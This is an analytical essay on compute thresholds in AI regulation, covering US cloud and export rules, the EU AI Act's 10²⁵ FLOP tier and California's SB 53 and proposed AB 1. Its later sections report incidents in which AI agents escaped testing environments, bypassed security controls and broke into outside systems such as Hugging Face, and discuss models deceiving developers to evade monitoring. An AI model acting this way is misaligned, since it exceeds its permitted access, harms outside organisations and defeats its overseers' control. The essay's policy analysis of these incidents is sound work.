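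A cloud company can easily cut off a customer at any moment because the chips never leave its building, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip after shipping it. Heim and Egan made this point to the Commerce Department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*. They argue that it makes cloud rules more precise than export bans.

### Checks on foreign customers

Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose that cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a model that could be used for malicious hacking. Until the department chose its own test, that meant any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold. The report would have had to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to report their own foreign customers in the same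 way, through the US provider.

The department published its proposal in January 2024. It combined these reports with a Customer Identification Program, which would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal was narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme in that it left out American customers, including almost every leading developer. It was also broader, because the order's instructions on identity had no compute threshold. Resellers would have had to verify every foreign person who opened an account, and keep a record of payment details, telephone numbers, and the IP address and time of each administrative login. Unless the department granted an exemption, a student abroad who rented a small server would have fallen under the same rule as a company training a frontier model.

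Trump's revocation removed the order's instruction on reporting training runs. It left in place an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which is the older basis for identity checks on foreign customers. Even so, cloud companies' general duty to report appears never to have taken effect. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). There would be little need for this bill if the companies already had to report. The idea that outsiders can check a developer's compute from billing records has therefore not yet been properly tested.

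Congress has also considered whether export controls should cover renting computing power. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by giving the department power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval. It was evidently not law by late June, when the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act complained that customers could still rent the chips they were barred from buying.

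The department has since used its existing power over chips. In January 2026 it made customer checks a condition of certain chip sales to China. The buyer must use "rigorous" procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips (Federal Register, 2026). A much wider rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), followed on November 19. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

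"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. This measure is, in effect, a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need just over a year to complete 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for 10²⁶. The 2023 order's threshold for clusters was over a hundred times higher.

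Customer checks continued after the order ended, but their purpose changed. They now help keep computing power from foreign rivals, and they come with a licence. Egan and Heim were most interested in using checks to give early warning of dangerous models, wherever someone trains them. That would require checks on American customers too.

### Objections to customer checks

Customers may not want their cloud company to tell the government what they are doing. Egan and Heim answer that the provider already has the usage data for billing, so a check on compute requires no new intrusion. This is a good answer about the provider but a weaker one about the government, which doesn't have the data now. The loss of privacy depends largely on which records the rule covers. A yearly total of chip-hours reveals little about a customer, whereas the login records in the 2023 order could show when its staff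 worked and from where. Some providers also compete with their customers. Google, for example, develops its own models and rents chips to Anthropic, and a duty to classify customers' jobs would give it a reason to look more closely at those jobs.

Neither paper estimates what the scheme would cost cloud companies. Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect because their proposal covers only customers with workloads worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. At $2 an hour, 28 million chip-hours cost $56 million, and a provider already knows a good deal about any customer who spends that much. The cost of verifying every foreign account, by contrast, rises with the number of customers. Customers may also move to providers in countries without such checks. Egan and Heim propose international agreement to address this, and they concede that the scheme needs it in the long run. The November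 rule achieves some of the same effect by covering American chips abroad.

A developer could divide a run of 10²⁶ operations among ten cloud companies, each of which would see only 10²⁵. This is difficult because chips training the same model have to keep exchanging updates. For a model with 400 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, one full set of updates is 800 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If each training step covers 16 million tokens, a run on 15 trillion tokens has about 940,000 steps, and sending one set of updates per step would alone take nearly two years.

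However, developers can get around much of this. Researchers have trained models by exchanging updates only once every few hundred steps. Exchanging them once every 500 steps would cut the two years to a day and a half. A developer could also move a partly trained model from one provider to the next and continue training there.

Regulators could detect a split training run by adding up its pieces. Providers could send records of large jobs to a central office, under code names if necessary, and the office could look for fragments that belong together. The November rule does something similar when it counts linked data centres as one. But catching more evasion this way means recording more innocent customers, because the office needs records of smaller jobs. To catch a 10²⁶ run split ten ways, it needs records of jobs from 10²⁵ upwards, and a job of that size costs about $14 million on the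 earlier assumptions.

Developers such as Google and Meta can train models in their own data centres, where no outside provider checks them. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might monitor their own use, but leave the details to further research. Heim and colleagues say more firmly that a company should not avoid the checks by labelling its use internal, and they count in-house computing departments as providers. This closes the legal gap, but the company is then checking itself, so its records are no more independent than the developer reports they are meant to confirm. The 2023 order's cluster reports did give the government the locations of the largest sites, which inspectors could have used as a starting point. Checks built into the chips could in theory provide the independent evidence that is missing.

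A milder version of this problem affects companies that do rent computing power, because a cloud company has less reason to check a customer closely if it partly owns that customer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

### How light the reports and checks are

The five questions give different answers for the developer reports, the proposed customer checks and the export rule now in force:

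| | Quarterly reports, 2024 proposal | Customer checks of Egan and Heim | Export rule, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many companies? | Up to 15, without the biological models | Cloud companies, for customers above a compute threshold | Chip exporters, and data centres that serve companies from listed countries |
| What must they do? | Send a notice and answer questions | Verify identity, keep records, report high-risk customers | Investigate customers' ownership and apply for licences |
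| Permission first? | No | Not normally, but the government can have a customer refused | Yes, above the threshold |
| Who sees the information? | The Commerce Department | The provider, and the department for reported customers | The department, through licence applications |
| Who pays? | Developers and cluster owners, about 5,000 hours a year in all | Cloud companies | Data centres and chip exporters |

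The quarterly reporting requirement was about as light as a binding rule can be, so the criticism that compute rules would cripple the industry does not apply to it. It can instead be criticized as too weak, because its main benefit was to give officials advance warning of a dangerous model, which is of little use unless they can act on it.

Customer checks are even lighter for developers. An honest developer might notice only a longer form when opening an account. The cloud company does the checking and is responsible if it misidentifies a customer, so it has good reason to be overcautious and turn away small foreign customers whose documents are hard to verify. Egan and Heim's compute threshold is the main protection against this, because it exempts those customers from the scheme.

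Reports and checks are also more useful together. A developer's report describes what the model can do but comes from an interested party, while the cloud company's record is more independent but contains almost nothing about the model. A government with both could at least notice when a customer had bought enough chip-hours for a 10²⁶ run but filed no report. California's SB 27 uses part of this idea in its monthly reports on compute.

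## The EU AI Act's compute line for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives officials power over dangerous models, whereas the quarterly reports proposed in the United States would only have warned them about such models. Under the Act, a developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must look for serious risks and reduce them. If the developer fails to do so, the European Commission can fine it or have its model taken off the market.

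The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Council and the European Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law. The Act now contains both a compute rule and a broad set of rules on uses, so the two can be compared directly.

### How the Act covers a model

The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a model belongs to this tier if it has "high impact capabilities". Because measuring capabilities is slow and contentious, the article presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A model below the threshold is not presumed harmless, and it still belongs in the tier if tests show high-impact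 capabilities.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Most developers will know before training starts, and the two weeks run from when they know.

Along with the notification, a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that this challenge to the presumption must rest on what the model can do, so being a small company is no defence. This requirement is awkward given the early deadline, because a developer that notifies before training has no model to test yet and can argue only from forecasts or from something unusual in the design.

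The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data among the criteria. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive. A developer whose model is designated must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

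Designation matters more as developers need less compute to reach the same ability, but it is slower and more discretionary than a compute threshold. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, so its alerts are unlikely to have played much part so far.

### Counting compute for smaller and modified models

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower threshold, which decides whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the model must have taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train and be able to generate language. A training run of that size costs about $140,000, which small companies can afford.

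The duties at this level are much lighter. Developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out.

Developers often make a smaller version of a large model, either by training a small model on the large one's outputs (distillation) or by storing the parameters in fewer bits (quantisation). The guidelines count the original model's compute towards the new version's total, because most of these versions would otherwise fall below the threshold. A distilled version that took 10²² FLOP still counts as general-purpose if the larger model passed 10²³.

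Companies that modify another developer's model take on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines. Under the guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or some $18 million of computing. A business that adapts a model to its own documents will use far less.

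### What developers above 10²⁵ FLOP must do

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of top-tier models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial (red-team) testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model secure. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

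The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice written by independent experts. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant developers have signed. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

The Code requires much more work than the two working weeks a quarter estimated above for the American reports. One of its commitments requires a company to assign four separate responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to give the people who hold them enough staff, money and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting that commitment and includes a detailed checklist. These arrangements are ordinary for a laboratory with thousands of employees but would be a noticeable burden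 for a forty-person start-up that had spent $14 million on a training run, although the report does take proportionality into account.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. During that year, its AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. These remain its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If they fail, the office can demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

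Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3% figure is higher only for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a smaller developer just over the compute threshold faces a maximum fine of €15 million, about as much as the training run cost.

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Such requests are a step before a possible formal investigation.

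These requests also give the best available hint of how many companies are in the top tier, which covers developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that these developers received additional questions under Article 55. If the AI Office wrote to all the main developers, the tier has fewer companies than the thirty-odd that received requests. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the number at "a handful". Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models, but it does not appear to have done so yet.

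On September 11 a Commission spokesman, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying Euronews, reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these cases.

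The Act may not fully apply to cases like that of OpenAI's agent, which escaped from a testing environment, because its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). If the exemption does cover such cases, a developer could pass 10²⁵ FLOP and run a dangerous model internally for some time before all the duties applied. The Commission would still learn of the model in advance through the early notification.

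### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

The Commission's workload depends on how many models pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and that number keeps rising. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast it to the end of 2028. Their method starts from the total supply of computing power and divides it up:

1. They project that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical trend in training (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the first.
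2. They assume that 40% of it goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest goes to experiments and to running models.
3. They assume that the year's largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of the training total.
4. They divide the training total among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Typically about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about a tenth as much to the next size band down.
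5. They draw models at random from each band until its compute runs out, count those above each threshold, and repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times.

The results below are medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two rows are running totals, while the third counts only models released that year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
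| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% range. This gives only limited support, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. They also acknowledge that the 3:1 weighting is subjective. The medians probably undercount because their source is a database of notable models, although few models near the frontier go unnoticed. However, they also count some models that are never sold in the EU. If developers keep getting more out of less compute, fewer models will pass 10²⁶ than forecast.

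The upward trend is much more certain than the exact numbers. In the median forecast, about 32 models cross the EU's threshold in 2026 and about 48 in 2028, without any change in the law. Models at the threshold also fall further behind the largest ones. In 2023 the largest known training run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the threshold. The median forecast has three models above 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028, and a model at the threshold would use less than a thousandth of the compute of any of them. Its developer would still have to carry out the evaluations and risk assessments that legislators designed for the most advanced models.

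The regulator's costs also rise. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the office's planned staffing looks inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about one official for each model in the median forecast for 2028.

### What a moving threshold gives up

A threshold can instead move with the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator looks up the largest run to date and, for the next three months, regulates any new model trained with at least a tenth of that compute. The number of models covered then stays at about 15 a year. A moving threshold isn't necessarily lighter than a fixed one, though. In 2024, a tenth of the largest run was less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so this threshold would have covered more models than the EU's.

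The main weakness of a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run is that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may not rise as the largest runs grow. Suppose that models first give amateurs real help with a bioweapon at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, when the largest run is 10²⁷. The threshold is then 10²⁶ and covers them. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it passes 10²⁸ within two years and lifts the threshold above 10²⁷. A new model of 3 × 10²⁶ with the same dangerous ability would then be exempt, just as more companies could afford to train one. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. A moving threshold suits a regulator looking for abilities nobody has seen before, but it is a poor way to contain known ones.

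Developers would also be less certain whether the rules covered their models, because coverage would depend on how much compute their largest competitor had used, and that competitor might not publish its figures. One enormous training run could release every other developer from its duties at the next quarterly update.

The EU's threshold is a fixed number meant to capture a changing group of models. The Commission explained in 2024 that the tier is for the most advanced models "at that point in time", and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. The article mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but the first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second a reason to raise it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends pairing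 any threshold with a mechanism for updating it. The EU has done so, but the threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ since 2024, though the Commission says it is under review.

### Beside the rules for high-risk uses

The Act's rules on high-risk systems apply regardless of how much compute was used to train them. They cover AI used in eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A small company that sells software for screening job applicants can fall under these rules even if its model cost a few hundred dollars to train.

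The two parts of the Act give different answers to the five questions:

| | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | High-risk uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many companies? | Probably fewer than the thirty-odd that received requests | Far more, with no compute threshold |
| What must they do? | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | Manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, provide for human oversight, register the system |
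| Permission first? | No, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn | No general licence, but a conformity assessment before sale |
| Who sees the information? | Mainly the AI Office; the public gets a summary of the training content | Regulators, and the public through an EU database |
| Who pays? | A few developers, and taxpayers through the AI Office | The makers and users of the systems, and taxpayers through national regulators |

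The reach of the high-risk rules is hard to quantify. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The remaining 15% includes chatbots and other systems that only have to meet transparency rules, so the high-risk share is smaller. But the pool of companies that could be covered is large. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, extended simplified paperwork from small firms to somewhat larger ones. The Commission counted 8,250 companies in that size band alone, though many of them will never make a high-risk system.

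The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, because technical standards and other support were not ready. The rules for sensitive areas moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Raposo (2026) considers the high-risk rules excessive in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", since they mostly delayed the rules.

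The compute tier kept to its timetable, which is a point in favour of narrow rules. The AI Office could begin by writing to a few dozen companies, while the high-risk rules needed standards for products as different as medical devices and recruitment software. But the compute tier did not lighten the high-risk rules, which the makers of those products still have to prepare for. Until December 2027, only the compute tier of the Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their AI.

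## California's SB 53 and its proposed replacement

California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold ten times the EU's and requires much less of the companies above it. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. In December 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, legislators introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold and add much heavier duties.

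### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million of computing to train, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The bill would also have covered models fine-tuned (trained further from an existing model) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million.

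The cost threshold would have kept the bill from covering smaller companies as chips improved. If costs fell at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run that cost $140 million would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and the bill would no longer cover it.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down fully before they began training it. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have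 judged for themselves whether a model was safe enough, rather than needing a licence, but a bad judgement could have been illegal.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, recounts that critics also objected to the bill's new liability for harms and its requirement that cloud companies check their customers. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

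In his veto message, Newsom instead objected to the bill's trigger, writing that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. He had a point, since specialised models such as AlphaFold 2 take far less compute. But this is a reason to cover more models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and dropped most of the duties, so his objection applies to it just as well. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's opening findings, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

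### Whom SB 53 covers

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later stages, so the bill avoids the dispute over whether only pre-training should count.

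A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has used that much compute itself, or has started training and intends to. If a start-up takes an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and adds 10²⁴ FLOP of its own training, the result is a frontier model, but the start-up is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law.

Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which meet a second threshold of more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. A laboratory with investors but no revenue could therefore spend $140 million on a training run and have only the basic duties.

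Very few companies appear to be above both thresholds. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's estimates: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These counts may well be too low, since many developers publish too little to estimate their compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

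### What SB 53 requires

The duties divide as follows. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, is the state agency that coordinates responses to disasters.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | None | Publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year |
| New model | Publish a short report on its intended uses, restrictions, languages and release date | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
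| Internal use | None | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incident | Report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Employees | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates |
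| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework is the most demanding item. It must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The law leaves the content of these policies to the company. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the final bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

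Once a company publishes a framework, it must comply with it. Because a company can face a penalty for skipping a test it promised, it has some reason to promise less, though employees, customers and journalists can read the framework and complain if it promises too little. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. A developer can publish its report when it releases the model, and no official has to read the report first. The developer also doesn't have to hire outside evaluators. According to CSIS, legislators added that requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says the bill was weakened because of lobbying by the technology industry.

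The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. It is less than 1% of the cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run and 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million. California's penalties could add up over several violations, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

The whistleblower rules are stronger because an employee can sue without waiting for the Attorney General. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these rules protect only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who reports a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

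Companies publish their frameworks and release reports but may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Incident reports and summaries about internal use stay confidential. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies.

### Similar triggers in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), compares them with California's. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. His support is notable because free-market think tanks like AEI do not usually favor new state regulation.

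New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to a Carnegie Endowment description at the time (2025). According to CSIS, an early version required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers. It also covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, probably in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. The final act has none of these provisions and uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. It is stricter than SB 53 on incident reporting, giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days.

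Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to have an outside evaluator examine their work, a requirement that New York and California dropped. It also places duties on the evaluators. Otherwise it resembles SB 53, including the 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. An outside evaluation costs a developer more than publishing a plan, but it gives the state a source of information other than the company.

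### The first year

SB 53 was meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, explains that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what the companies say. The checking is much less developed than the rest of this arrangement, because the law gives no official the right to test a model or inspect a laboratory.

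The report calls the law a critical first step and names three pieces of unfinished business. California needs more capable evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI. (One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.)

The need for better information about AI incidents became obvious in 2026. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to bypass security controls and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to a lawyer's account in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It is unclear whether this or any other incident in the past year met the law's reporting threshold, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's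 *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the official summary of AB 1 by its author. Much of what is known about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

The wording of SB 53 explains the doubt. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
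2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means a single event involving a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The event must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

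A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can qualify only as the fourth. The company would have to conclude that its agents had deceived it, not merely ignored its instructions, and that the deception made a disaster on the scale of the second more likely. Its lawyers could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

The compute threshold creates a separate gap. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents that involve frontier models but only encourages them to report others. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP escaped its developer's control and killed someone, the law would not require a report. Better definitions of an incident would not cover this case unless legislators also lowered the threshold or stopped using it for incident reports.

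Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety rules in September 2026, after alarm over such incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development, and powers to order a shutdown in an emergency and to cap AI self-improvement.

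It also recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Read literally, that would remove the compute threshold for those standards and cover the small developers that SB 53 was meant to exempt. Legislators have so far preferred to lower the threshold.

California began rewriting SB 53 before the law had produced much evidence of its own. The first yearly summary of incidents and the first review of the law's definitions are not due until January 2027. In that review, the Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions still fit the frontier of AI development and whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature acts. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend its threshold without a new law.

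### What AB 1 would change

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7, 2026. The bill would keep SB 53's structure but rewrite much of its content.

One group of changes would extend the law to more models. The compute threshold would fall to 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the EU's, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the bill. By the CSIS figures, that would raise the number of covered models from three to about eighteen. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above the lower threshold, compared with 24 above the current one. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wants a lower threshold.

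The test for a large developer would change from revenue to spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would close the gap for rich laboratories without revenue, because a single 10²⁶ run, at $140 million, would qualify a company. A developer that had trained one model just above 10²⁵, for about $14 million, would come under the basic duties for the first time, but the heaviest duties would apply only if it spent over $86 million more that year.

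*What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that AB 1 also lowers the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. This change adds no companies, but it widens the range of dangers that covered companies must assess. The lower threshold alone would not have covered a break-in that hurt nobody. To cover such incidents, the bill expands the definition of a reportable incident to include the loss-of-control cases of summer 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

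The remaining changes make the duties heavier. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. An hour is little time to work out what several hundred agents have been doing, so early reports would probably be rough. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. This duty would cover the research period, when the EU's rules may not fully apply to a model.

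The greatest departure from SB 53 is that the state would assign independent evaluators to large developers, where they would be embedded and examine the company's work continuously. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, describes them as outside auditors. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations resident inspectors at power plants. State assignment would keep companies from choosing auditors likely to be lenient, a familiar weakness of audits, but it does not settle where the evaluators will come from. California has only just passed laws to register AI auditors and recognise independent verification bodies, and Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

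Finally, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. This power would place little burden on developers unless the state used it, but a mistaken order could interrupt a service on which many businesses depend. The office, whose experience is with fires and earthquakes, would also have to judge, perhaps within hours, whether an AI model is out of control. The evaluators would help it decide, since they would already know the company's systems.

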